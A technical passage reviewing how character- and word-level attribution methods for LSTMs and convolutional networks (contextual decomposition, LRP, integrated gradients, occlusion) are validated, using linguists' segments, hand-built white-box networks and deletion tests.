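The first term is the score of the chosen letters. In a bidirectional network, the head takes the final states of the forward and backward passes as input, so a letter's score is the sum of its scores in the two directions.

The total is exact because each step only regroups terms that add up to the network's own values. In *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) measured an average error below 0.001 percent in their LSTM's logits, but they point out that this figure doesn't measure whether the credit went to the right words. A rule that assigned all 15 products to the rest would give an equally exact total, but the resulting map would be useless.

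The division of credit depends on several choices: averaging over orders, always adding the constant first when averaging, crediting those five products, and leaving the output gate whole. Murdoch and colleagues put the constant first because doing so improved the results, and left the output gate whole because splitting it did not improve them.

The rule for products can greatly reduce a letter's score. Suppose the forget gate is 0.95 at each of the five letters after a chosen letter, with 0.6 coming from the constant and 0.35 from the other letters. The cell still holds 77 percent of what the chosen letter put there. Because other letters helped to keep the gate open, the method assigns only $0.6^5$, or 8 percent, to the chosen letter and the difference to the rest.

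Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) object to this rule in *Analysing Neural Language Models*. They note that a subject determines whether a later verb is singular or plural, but the words in between determine when the network needs that information. Their generalised version credits the chosen words whenever they supply the content, even if other words control the gate. In the example above, the letter would get the full 77 percent.

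They also show how much the order of addition matters. In an LSTM language model choosing between singular and plural verbs, they measured how often the subject's part of the score favored the correct form when they ignored all interactions with constants. For simple sentences with a singular subject, it did so 7.7 percent of the time with constants first and 69.7 percent of the time with an average over all orders. Their overall conclusions were the same either way.

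Part of the score came from the gates' constants rather than from any word. This part favoured the singular verb in at least 97 percent of sentences with a singular subject, but favoured the plural verb in at most 33 percent of those with a plural subject. Singular was the model's default, even though plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common in its training text. A heat map over letters or words cannot show such a default, even though a prediction may depend on it.

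### Grammatical features of Finnish, Spanish and Swedish words

In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) applied contextual decomposition to letters. Their networks predicted grammatical features, such as gender, number and tense, from a single word without its sentence. One was a bidirectional LSTM with 100 units in each direction. The other was a convolutional network with pattern detectors one to six letters wide, and it kept only each detector's strongest response along the word. Each feature had its own classification head, with "not applicable" as a possible value.

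The table gives the average accuracy over all features, in percent. The baseline always predicts each feature's most common value.

| Language | Baseline | Convolutional | LSTM | Hand-segmented pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 82.20 | 94.81 | 95.13 | 278 |
| Spanish | 72.39 | 88.93 | 89.33 | 340 |
| Swedish | 69.79 | 90.09 | 89.45 | 137 |

The last column describes the standard for judging the maps. Miikka Silfverberg and Mans Hulden had manually divided 300 words in each language into meaningful segments and, where possible, matched each grammatical feature to particular letters. Godin and colleagues kept only the word-feature pairs that had such a match.

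The Spanish adjective "económicas" ("economic", feminine plural) consists of the stem "económic", "a" for feminine, and "s" for plural. In Godin and colleagues' maps, "a" has the highest score for feminine and "s" has the highest for plural. Both maps use the same split of the word's final vector among its letters, but the gender head and the number head apply different weights to the parts, so the same letter can be dark in one map and pale in the other.

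Godin and colleagues ranked sets of letters of the same size as the hand-marked segment by their score for the correct label, then checked whether the segment was among the top one, two or three. When they considered only consecutive letters, it was in the top two in 76 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the language and the network. When they considered any set of letters, consecutive or not, it was in the top two in more than 67 percent of cases for Spanish and Swedish and more than 50 percent for Finnish. The second test is harder because there are more sets to rank. A ten-letter word such as "económicas" has 9 consecutive pairs but 45 pairs in all.

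These figures are well above chance. Two random guesses would find a one-letter segment in a ten-letter word 20 percent of the time. But chance is a weak baseline because these languages often mark grammar at the end of the word. A rule that always ranked the last letter first and the next-to-last letter second would find both segments of "económicas" without using a network. Godin and colleagues don't report how well such a rule would do.

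### Letters that matter together

The Swedish word "kronor" is the plural of "krona", and linguists mark "or" as the plural segment. The highest-scoring pair of letters was "o" and "r" for the convolutional network, but the initial "k" and final "r" for the LSTM, with "or" second. Godin and colleagues conclude that the interaction between a stem letter and a suffix letter influenced the LSTM more than the one within the suffix. Because "k" and the final "r" are not adjacent, the LSTM's top pair matches the linguists' segment if only consecutive letters are considered, but not if any pair is allowed.

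Scores for single letters can miss such effects entirely. Suppose the final "r" opens an input gate by 0.5, and the network's memory of the "o" before it supplies content worth 2. Together they add 1 to the cell. If "o" is the only chosen letter, another letter controls the gate, so the product goes to the rest. If "r" is the only chosen letter, the content comes from another letter, and the product goes to the rest again. Both letters look blank although the pair contributes 1. Murdoch and colleagues measure this with an interaction score, the score of two groups together minus their separate scores:

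$$
I(A,B) = s(A \cup B) - s(A) - s(B)
$$

They used it to study negation. To get the interaction score for "not good", they subtracted the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of the phrase. In their film-review classifier, negations that made a phrase positive had clearly different interaction scores from those that made it negative.

A nonzero interaction score doesn't always indicate a rule about a combination. The classifier only counts letters and has no rule about "aaa", but the three a's in "aaabb" together score 1.021, less than three times the single-a score of 0.432, because $\tanh$ flattens as its input grows.

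Saphra and Lopez apply the same subtraction to whole hidden states and divide the size of the difference by the size of the joint part. In their LSTM language model, two words interacted more strongly when the sentence's grammar linked them closely, even among pairs the same number of words apart.

Displaying interactions is difficult because a six-letter word has 63 possible sets of letters. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, build a tree of selected groups. Their method starts with single words, repeatedly extends the highest-ranking groups by one neighbouring word until they cover the whole sentence, and shows each group's score. In one misclassified film review, the model correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative, and the error appeared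 only when the two phrases were joined. The method would also work on letters, but because it adds only neighbours, it would miss a pair such as the "k" and final "r" of "kronor". Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, note this limitation in several extensions of contextual decomposition.

Groups of letters can also count for and against the same class. Many Spanish feminine words end in "a", but so does the verb form "gusta" ("likes"), which has no gender. Godin and colleagues analysed this case with the convolutional network, not the LSTM. The final "a" counted towards feminine, the stem "gust" counted against it, and the network correctly classified the word as "not applicable". A map of single letters would show the effect of the "a" clearly, but it could spread the stem's effect thinly over four letters, or miss it if the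 network responds only to the four letters together.

To see whether this was typical, they took all the test words that end in "a" and aren't feminine. The network wrongly labelled 44 of them feminine and got 199 right. For each word, they found the set of letters with the strongest evidence for feminine and the set with the strongest evidence against it. Neither the evidence for feminine (p = 1.000) nor the evidence against it (p = 0.070) differed significantly between the mislabelled and correctly labelled words at their threshold of 0.05.

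They nevertheless conclude that the network avoids the wrong label by finding enough negative evidence. The map of "gusta" fits this conclusion, as does the significant difference in negative evidence between the 199 correctly labelled words and the feminine words that the network recognised as feminine. But the comparison that bears directly on why the network mislabelled 44 words is only suggestive.

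### What agreement with linguists can establish

The Finnish word "olivat" ("were") shows why a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. Its segments are the stem "ol", "i" for past tense, and "vat" for third person plural. Both networks correctly predicted past tense. The highest score is on "i" in the convolutional network's map but on "v" in the LSTM's map.

The LSTM may use a different rule from the linguists'. A "v" can't mark the past by itself, because the present-tense form "ovat" also has one. But "i" occurs in many Finnish words that aren't past-tense verbs, and a following "vat" helps confirm that the "i" marks tense. Some evidence suggests that the LSTM uses such combinations. Among the past-tense words it labelled correctly, "i" was the top single letter in 69 percent, "t" in 22 percent and "v" in 4 percent. One of the most common sets of top three letters was "i", "v" and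 "t", as in "olivat".

The heat map could also be wrong. If "v" opens a gate that lets the memory of "i" through, contextual decomposition doesn't assign the product of the gate and the memory to either letter alone. The single-letter ranking then depends on the remaining terms, and "v" could rank first even though the past-tense score would fall sharply without "i".

Experiments on the network could distinguish these explanations, which comparing the map with the linguists' segment can't do. One experiment would replace the "i" with several other letters in turn, average the drop in the past-tense logit, and do the same for "v". If replacing "i" causes a much larger drop than replacing "v", the map misranks the letters. If replacing "v" causes the much larger drop, the linguists' segment is the wrong standard for this network. Replacing both at once would show whether they act together.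 The replacements would often produce strings that aren't Finnish, so the network's reactions to them would have to be interpreted with some caution.

As with the DNA motifs, scoring maps by their agreement with the linguists' segments can penalise a faithful map, because the segments stay the same whatever rule the network uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it. Comparing an accurate map with the segments can refute the claim that the network follows the linguists' rules, but it can't refute the map itself.

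Networks also learn real patterns outside the hand-made segments. Both of Godin and colleagues' networks used the "d" of Spanish words such as "ciudad" ("city") as evidence for feminine gender, and the convolutional one also used the "ió" of words such as "precisión". Grammarians list "d" and "ión" as typical endings of feminine nouns, but the "a" rule doesn't cover them.

The agreement between the maps and the marked segments still makes it likely that the maps are roughly right on average. The networks predict the features much better than the baseline, so they must use informative letters, and the marked segments are usually the most informative ones. A map unrelated to the network would be unlikely to find these segments in 76 to 93 percent of cases, unless it simply favoured the ends of words. However, the agreement gives little help in judging a single surprising map, such as that of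 "olivat".

Murdoch and colleagues' own validation has a similar weakness. They compared their word scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for their scores, 0.72 for integrated gradients (which averages gradients), and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for their scores, slightly below the 0.56 for Murdoch and Szlam's earlier method. Arras, Osman and colleagues object in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) that the linear classifier ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. A faithful map of the LSTM should differ from the linear weights wherever context matters.

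*Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) makes the same inference. In its heat maps of Turkish language models, grammatical endings outweigh stems when the models identify parts of speech, and the paper concludes that the models base these decisions on word structure rather than on capitalisation or context. It also cites a pruning experiment in which models stayed accurate as long as the core word parts remained, which is better evidence because it changes what the models can use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the faithfulness of explanations as an open validation problem, partly because the available measures rest on different assumptions.

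### A planted character

Godin and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on linguists. They trained a convolutional network to tell singular from plural Spanish words, adding an artificial character to the start of each singular word with probability $p$ and each plural word with probability $1-p$. At $p = 1$ the character determines the answer, and at $p = 0.5$ it carries no information about the class. They then added the character to singular test words and checked which letter had the highest score, repeating the experiment with five random starting points.

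At $p = 1$, the network labelled every such word correctly, and the planted character always had the highest score. As $p$ fell, the planted character had the highest score less often and the real singular ending had it more often. At $p = 0.5$, the planted character was irrelevant. The map thus changed with what the network had learned, which a map that always favoured word endings could not have done.

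However, this check provides little evidence about LSTMs. The convolutional network has no gates, so its decomposition avoids the 15 products and the choice of which to credit. The check also tests only one decisive character, not a pair like those in "kronor" and "olivat". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, later planted pairs of words in the training data of a bidirectional LSTM, but they tested attribution methods other than contextual decomposition.

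Arras and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs with a single hidden unit that had learned to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. For addition, the scores matched the numbers almost perfectly. For subtraction, the correlation between the first number and its score should have been near 1, but it averaged −0.26. They suspect that the gates were saturated, which would make the method's averaging step inaccurate. Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers. Spelling also depends on order, so this failure is a reason to doubt the method's maps of letters.

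The method did much better in a sentiment test in which Arras and colleagues removed words from film reviews. Removing the words with the highest scores for the correct class reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing words chosen by testing the effect of deleting each one. The scores were worse at finding words that had pushed the classifier towards a mistake.

### Scores that still depend on context

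Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, criticise the claim that $\beta$ comes from the chosen words alone. The averaging formula for $y_1$ contains $y_2$, so changing the other words changes the score. In the toy classifier, a "b" on its own scores −0.432, but a "b" in "aaabb" scores −0.364. The score for the "v" in "olivat" can likewise come partly from the letters around it.

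Their remedy is to average over many contexts. In its simplest form, the method uses a language model to propose alternatives $\hat{x}$ for the words around a phrase $p$, and measures how much removing the phrase changes the class score $s$ each time:

$$
\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[\,s(\hat{x}) - s(\hat{x} \text{ without } p)\,\big]
$$

They also built a version that applies this averaging inside contextual decomposition, at each nonlinear step. Both versions did better than the original method in their automatic tests and human ratings. However, the average would show what "v" usually contributes when the letters around it vary, whereas someone investigating "olivat" may want to know what "v" did next to that particular "i".

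Singh and colleagues first applied the method's LSTM rules to convolutional networks, much as Godin and colleagues had done, and found that the rules worked poorly on deep image classifiers. They then divided each constant between the chosen and other parts in proportion to their sizes, and replaced the averaging step with the chosen part's own activation. Godin and colleagues' network is much shallower, so the poor results on deep classifiers don't show that their maps are wrong.

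### From letters to components of transformers

Later versions mostly score parts of the network instead of parts of the input. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to transformers and their attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Here $\beta$ usually starts as the difference between a head's activity on the current text and its average activity. The method follows this difference through the network to identify which other components it affects.

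Hsu and colleagues looked for the small groups of attention heads responsible for three simple tasks, such as completing the documentation of a computer program. Their rankings agreed closely with groups researchers had identified by hand, with an average AUC of 0.97. To test the selected heads without relying on human analysis, they removed the influence of all the other heads and found that the selected ones could fully reproduce the model's behaviour. The corresponding test for "olivat" would keep only the highest-scoring letters and check whether the LSTM still predicts past tense.

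*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses a variant of this method to choose which heads to adjust when adapting a model to languages with little training data. The variant doesn't need the specially matched examples, such as sentences with the names swapped, that the original uses to compute a head's average activity. It ranks heads by the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$, so the ranking doesn't show whether a head supports or opposes an answer. In a related approach, *DePass* (2025) splits each hidden state of a transformer into many parts instead of two and carries them all forward together. Applied to letters, this would give every letter its share in one pass, and the shares would add up to the whole, unlike the five single-letter scores of "aaabb".

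## Tests on LSTMs whose workings are known in advance

When a heat map gives the "v" of "olivat" the highest score for past tense, either the map is wrong or the network relies on the "v". We can't easily tell which, because the network's weights came from training and nobody knows what rules it follows. To avoid this problem, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, chose all the weights of four small LSTMs by hand. Hao therefore knew how each network reached its answers and could check whether the maps from five attribution methods matched. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists small networks with hand-set weights alongside linear models and decision trees, whose logic can also be inspected.

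### Five attribution methods

Occlusion replaces a character's vector with zeros and measures how much the class score falls. Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the score with respect to each entry of the vector. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the entry's value, so with one-hot vectors it keeps only the derivative for the letter that is present. Integrated gradients averages these derivatives along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. The path passes through weaker versions of the input, where a unit that is saturated on the real input may still respond to small changes.

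Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $x_{t,d}$ for entry $d$ of the vector at position $t$. In Hao's versions, the score of the character at position $t$ is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{occlusion:}\quad & z_k(x) - z_k(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)\\
\text{gradient saliency:}\quad & \sum_d \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_{t,d}}(x)\\
\text{gradient times input:}\quad & \sum_d x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_{t,d}}(x)\\
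\text{integrated gradients:}\quad & \sum_d x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_{t,d}}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha
\end{aligned}
$$

The fifth method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the logit and divides it among the units that produced it, in proportion to what each one added. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, back to the input. If unit $p$ has the value $a_p$ and feeds unit $q$ through the weight $w_{pq}$, and $s_q$ is the total that $q$ receives, the relevance of $p$ is:

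$$
R_p = \sum_q \frac{a_p w_{pq}}{s_q + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_q)}\,R_q
$$

The small constant $\epsilon$, which Hao sets to 0.001, prevents division by zero.

This rule covers sums, but an LSTM also multiplies gates by other values. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance of such a product to the value being gated and none to the gate. For one memory cell, leaving out $\epsilon$, this gives:

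$$
R(g_t) = \frac{i_t\,g_t}{c_t}\,R(c_t), \qquad R(c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t\,c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R(c_t)
$$

They reason that the gate has already had its effect by determining how much of the value passed through, and therefore how much relevance the value receives. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) later derived the same rule for standard LSTMs from a Taylor expansion. The relevance method for LSTMs in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) scores whole paths through the network, which makes it possible to compute the relevance of any set of units.

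The gate rule has a cost. If a character's only effect is to open or close a gate, LRP gives it no credit.

### The counting network

Hao's simplest network has the same design as the "aaabb" classifier, with one memory cell that goes up at each "a" and down at each "b". Working through the formulas for "aaabb", whose class score is 0.432, gives:

| Method | Each "a" | Each "b" | Sum over the five letters |
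|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.432 | −0.296 | 0.704 |
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | +0.320 | −0.320 | 0.320 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |
| LRP | +0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |

Since the network only counts, Hao expected the two letters to get scores of about the same size with opposite signs. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, they always did. Occlusion gave the rarer letter a smaller score because $\tanh$ is flatter further from zero. LRP produced the expected pattern on "aaabb" but not on some other strings.

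The saliency map is blank because of how Hao combines the derivatives. At every position, the derivative is +0.320 for "a" and −0.320 for "b", whichever letter is present, so the two cancel. Arras and colleagues square the derivatives before adding them, which would give all five letters the same score of 0.20 and so wouldn't distinguish the a's from the b's either.

All five maps are blank for the opposite class, "not more a's", because its logit is constant. Every letter still affects the class's probability through the softmax, so for a two-class classifier, explaining the difference between the two logits is safer.

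### Two networks that find the same pairs

Hao's second task is to decide whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc". The two letters must come in that order but needn't be adjacent, so "acb" counts as containing "ab". Hao built two networks that solve this task perfectly.

In the first network, four cells count the letters, and three more count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. An "a" opens the input gate of the cell that counts completed "ab" pairs, so that a later "b" can add to the count, but the "a" itself adds nothing. The class score depends only on the three pair counters.

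For "acb", the score is 0.53 with Hao's published weights. The "c" is irrelevant, and the network needs both of the other letters. Four of the methods divide the credit as follows:

| Method | "a" | "c" | "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.24 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0 | 0.04 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

All four correctly give no credit to the "c". LRP gives all the credit to the "b", because the "a" acts only through a gate. Integrated gradients instead gives over 90 percent of it to the "a". On the path from the blank input to the real one, the gate stays nearly shut until the input reaches about 88 percent of its full strength. The score then rises sharply as the gate opens, and integrated gradients attributes most of that rise to the "a".

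The scores from both methods add up to 0.53, so methods can disagree in this way even when their totals are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that some researchers use the total to measure faithfulness, and that methods designed to produce the right total pass this test trivially.

The second network simulates a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and can change state with each letter it reads. One state might mean "an a has appeared but no pair yet". At each step, the forget gate erases the whole memory. The new letter determines several possible next states, and the input gate lets through only the one that follows from the previous state. All information about earlier letters therefore passes through the input gate.

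On this network, gradient saliency, gradient times input and LRP assign relevance only to the last letter when they explain the predicted class. LRP assigns no relevance to gates, and the two gradient methods fail because the gates are saturated. For "acbb", all three methods highlight the final "b", although "acb" alone also contains a pair. Hao found no obvious pattern in the integrated gradients maps.

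Occlusion goes wrong in a different way. It replaces a letter with a vector of zeros, which matches no letter and happens to reset this network to its starting state. Blanking the "c" in "acb" therefore erases the network's record of the "a", so the irrelevant "c" gets as much credit as the other two letters.

People usually read a heat map as showing which characters the answer depends on. In both networks the answer depends on the same letters, so on this reading their maps should match. The difference between the maps could be defended if a map were meant to describe the mechanism, since the two networks work differently.

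### Deleting the highlighted letters

Hao compared the methods numerically with a deletion test on 100 random strings that contain at least one of the four pairs. The test deletes the letter with the highest score, draws a new map of the shorter string, and repeats this until no pair is left. The table shows the average percentage of the string that was deleted. Lower is better, because a good map should lead to the important letters quickly.

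| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random choice | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result on the counter network but is hardly better than chance on the automaton. Three methods score exactly 96.0 on the automaton because they always delete the last letter, which leaves a pair near the start of the string intact until almost everything after it has been deleted.

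Nobody knows beforehand whether a trained network works more like the counter or the automaton. A method's success on one classifier is therefore weak evidence that its heat maps for another will be accurate, even if the two classifiers give the same answers.

Methods with similarly good deletion scores can also give different explanations of a network's decisions. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, on networks that plan delivery routes. The three methods' success rates at finding an input whose disturbance changed the decision were within 2 percentage points of one another, but the methods highlighted different kinds of inputs.

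### Blank maps from saturated units

LRP fails in the counting network when part of a string contains equal numbers of a's and b's. In "aabba", the cell state returns to 0 after four letters. LRP passes relevance to the earlier cell state in proportion to that state's value, so none reaches the first four letters and the map colours only the final "a".

Hao suspected that saturated gates were responsible, because a gate of exactly 1 lets the a's and b's cancel completely. To test this, Hao varied how close the gates were to 1 and drew LRP maps for 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced prefix.

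| Gate value | Strings classified correctly (%) | Strings with a blank balanced prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.998 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9991 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.9997 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| 0.999994 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The changes that made the classifier more accurate also made its maps worse. At a gate value of 0.9997, it made no mistakes, but the balanced prefixes were blank in 42.1 percent of the strings. The average value left in the cell after a balanced prefix was then −0.00018, which is smaller in magnitude than LRP's constant of 0.001, so the constant absorbs most of the relevance. Without the constant, the earlier letters would get nearly their full scores unless the cell held exactly zero.

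Gradient methods fail when a unit's activation curve becomes flat. Hao varied the weight that sets how strongly each letter drives the candidate content in the pair-finding counter. Gradient times input gave useful maps at 0.7, the value used in the other tests, but blank maps at 8. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at 64. However, its maps for weights of 8, 16 and 64 looked clearly different, even though the amounts added to the counters differed by less than 0.001. The three networks compute almost the same function on real strings, but they respond differently to the partial letters along the integration path, which never occur in real text.

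Hao's last network reads a string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. After "[([]", for example, the answer is ")". The network stores the open brackets in order and uses steeply increasing weights to find the most recent one. It is so saturated that all three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, produce blank maps.

In theory, integrated gradients can't produce a blank map here, because its exact scores must add up to the difference between the LSTM's scores for the real input and the all-zero input, which isn't zero. The blank maps must therefore come from approximating the integral at a limited number of points, which can miss a very sudden jump. LRP did best on this task. It highlighted the matching bracket, and when that bracket wasn't the last symbol, it also coloured the other open brackets more faintly.

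### The same methods on trained networks

Several tests on trained LSTMs that used words or numbers rather than characters gave better results. Arras, Montavon and colleagues applied LRP with the gate rule to a bidirectional LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and blanked up to five words in each. In correctly classified sentences, blanking the words with the highest LRP scores reduced accuracy faster than blanking those with the highest squared gradients or blanking words at random. In misclassified sentences, blanking the words with the lowest LRP scores corrected the most mistakes, while blanking those with the lowest squared gradients corrected fewer than blanking words at random. A squared gradient is never negative, so the lowest values mark words that hardly matter, not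 words that count as evidence against the right class.

In their 2019 study, Arras and colleagues also tried these methods on the one-unit LSTMs that add or subtract two numbers. Contextual decomposition had failed on the subtraction networks. The networks had learned their weights, but the correct attribution was still known because only two numbers in each sequence mattered. For subtraction, the table shows how strongly each of these numbers correlated with its score, averaged over 50 networks, and what share of the total score the two numbers received.

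| Method | First number (ideal +1) | Second number (ideal −1) | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP with the gate rule | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, relevance split in proportion | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |

The third row shows that the results depend heavily on the gate rule. The rule used there divides the relevance of each product between the gate and the gated value in proportion to their sizes, and it fails almost completely on subtraction. It also failed on addition, where occlusion was nearly perfect. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails on subtraction because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and gave odd outputs when one was missing.

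Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested maps of real text without deleting anything. They shuffled sentences from a test set and joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents. If a classifier labels a hybrid as about electronics, the top-scoring word should be in a sentence from a post about electronics. They used Yelp reviews, which have two classes, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

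In a separate test, an LSTM read the words before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. The top-scoring word should be the verb's subject. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the LSTMs' top-scoring word was in the right place. The last column covers only correct predictions.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
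| LRP | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| Occlusion of one word | 74 | 60 | 86 |
| Gradient saliency | 67 | 25 | 63 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |

LRP did well in all three tests. The figures for finding the subject are less impressive given that always choosing the word just before the verb is right 66 percent of the time. Poerner and colleagues also warn that the answers counted as right in the hybrid test are imperfect, since a positive review may contain a negative sentence. They consider the figures more useful for comparing methods than for measuring absolute accuracy.

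These results are more compatible with Hao's than they seem. The hybrid test checks only a map's top word and accepts any word from a suitable sentence. If a classifier relied on "not" followed by "good", a map that coloured only "good" would pass. LRP makes this kind of mistake on the counter network, where it credits the "b" but not the "a". A map that always coloured the last word, as LRP does on the automaton, would usually fail. LRP's success therefore suggests that these trained LSTMs don't work like Hao's automaton, but LRP could still be missing one of two words that a classifier uses together.

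For the sentiment classifier, Arras and colleagues averaged LRP scores over 213 two-word phrases in which a negation such as "not" turned a positive word negative. For the negative class, the negation scored +2.5 and the positive word −1.4. If the negation had acted only through gates, its LRP score would have been zero, so the classifier must have carried at least some of the negation's effect in the gated values.

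### Hand-built and trained networks

The counter design is realistic in that LSTMs trained on strings such as "aaabbb" have learned to use memory cells as counters, according to earlier work that Hao cites.

The degree of saturation is less realistic. In Hao's main version of the counting network, the gates differ from 1 by less than a billionth of a billionth, though in the pair-finding counter a single "a" opens the input gate only to about 0.98. Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as saturated once it reached 0.9. In Hao's experiment, blank prefixes were rare at a gate value of 0.982 and became common only above about 0.999. Saturation in the usual sense is therefore not enough to blank an LRP map of this network.

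The automaton erases its memory after every letter, while Karpathy and colleagues observed some forget gates that stayed almost fully open. A trained LSTM could still behave like the automaton in some cells or for some decisions. One could check this by training LSTMs on the pair-finding task and drawing the same maps.

Trained networks may also suffer from saturation. Poerner and colleagues assumed that gradients did badly on the newsgroup LSTM because large cell values saturated $\tanh$. Integrated gradients should have corrected this, but it raised the hit rate only from 59 to 60 percent. They suggest that 50 steps along the path may have been too few. The same numerical problem would explain Hao's blank bracket maps.

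### Gradients that fade with distance

Hao's counters keep their values indefinitely, but in most trained cells the forget gates shrink the stored value over time. They also shrink its gradient along the direct path through the cell. With a forget gate of 0.9, only 0.5 percent of the gradient is left after 50 steps.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the effect on artificial 100-step sequences of random noise in which a block of values was raised for one class and lowered for the other. A good map should highlight the block, and its overlap score is 1 if it matches the block perfectly. The researchers compared a standard LSTM with a modified one that receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at each step, which gives the gradient a short route back to early inputs.

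| Position of the block | Accuracy of the standard LSTM | Overlap, standard LSTM | Overlap, modified LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The first row shows little about the map, because the standard LSTM was close to guessing and may not have used the block at all. The second row is much better evidence, because the network had to use the block to be right 98.6 percent of the time, yet the map did not highlight it. The overlap score depends on the size of the map's values as well as their position, so a correct but faint map would also score low. In the printed example, though, the colour appears only in the last few steps.

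The same problem appeared in brain scans of people doing various tasks. Each recording ended with a rest period, and networks trained on the rest periods alone could only guess the task. Yet more than 70 percent of the features that the standard LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the features picked out by the modified network's map reduced it by 6 percent, so the standard LSTM relied on inputs that its own map had missed.

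A phishing email of 1,500 characters is much longer than these sequences. If a gradient map of such an email is dark only near the end, the network may have used the ending, or the gradients for earlier characters may have faded. Moving the suspicious passage to the beginning and checking whether the class changes would help to distinguish these explanations. Fading should be less of a problem in classifiers that average all their hidden states, because every position has a direct route to the output. In the experiment, averaging raised the overlap for the middle block from 0.000 to 0.038.

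### Inputs that no longer look like text

In a deletion test, removing words or letters from an email soon produces text unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's output may then reflect how unusual the text is more than the importance of what was deleted. Hao's task avoids this problem because any sequence of a's, b's, c's and d's is a valid input.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. In one reading-comprehension example, this reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

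The three tasks were a reading task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about pictures. In each task, fewer than three words were left on average, and people couldn't make sense of what remained. On the reading task, their score fell from 81 to 32, and they had almost no preference between these shortened questions and randomly shortened ones.

This affects the sufficiency measure, which keeps only the highlighted part and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A map that highlighted only "did" would get an excellent score, although "did" hardly explains how the model answered the full question. The maps were also unstable. In one example, removing one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

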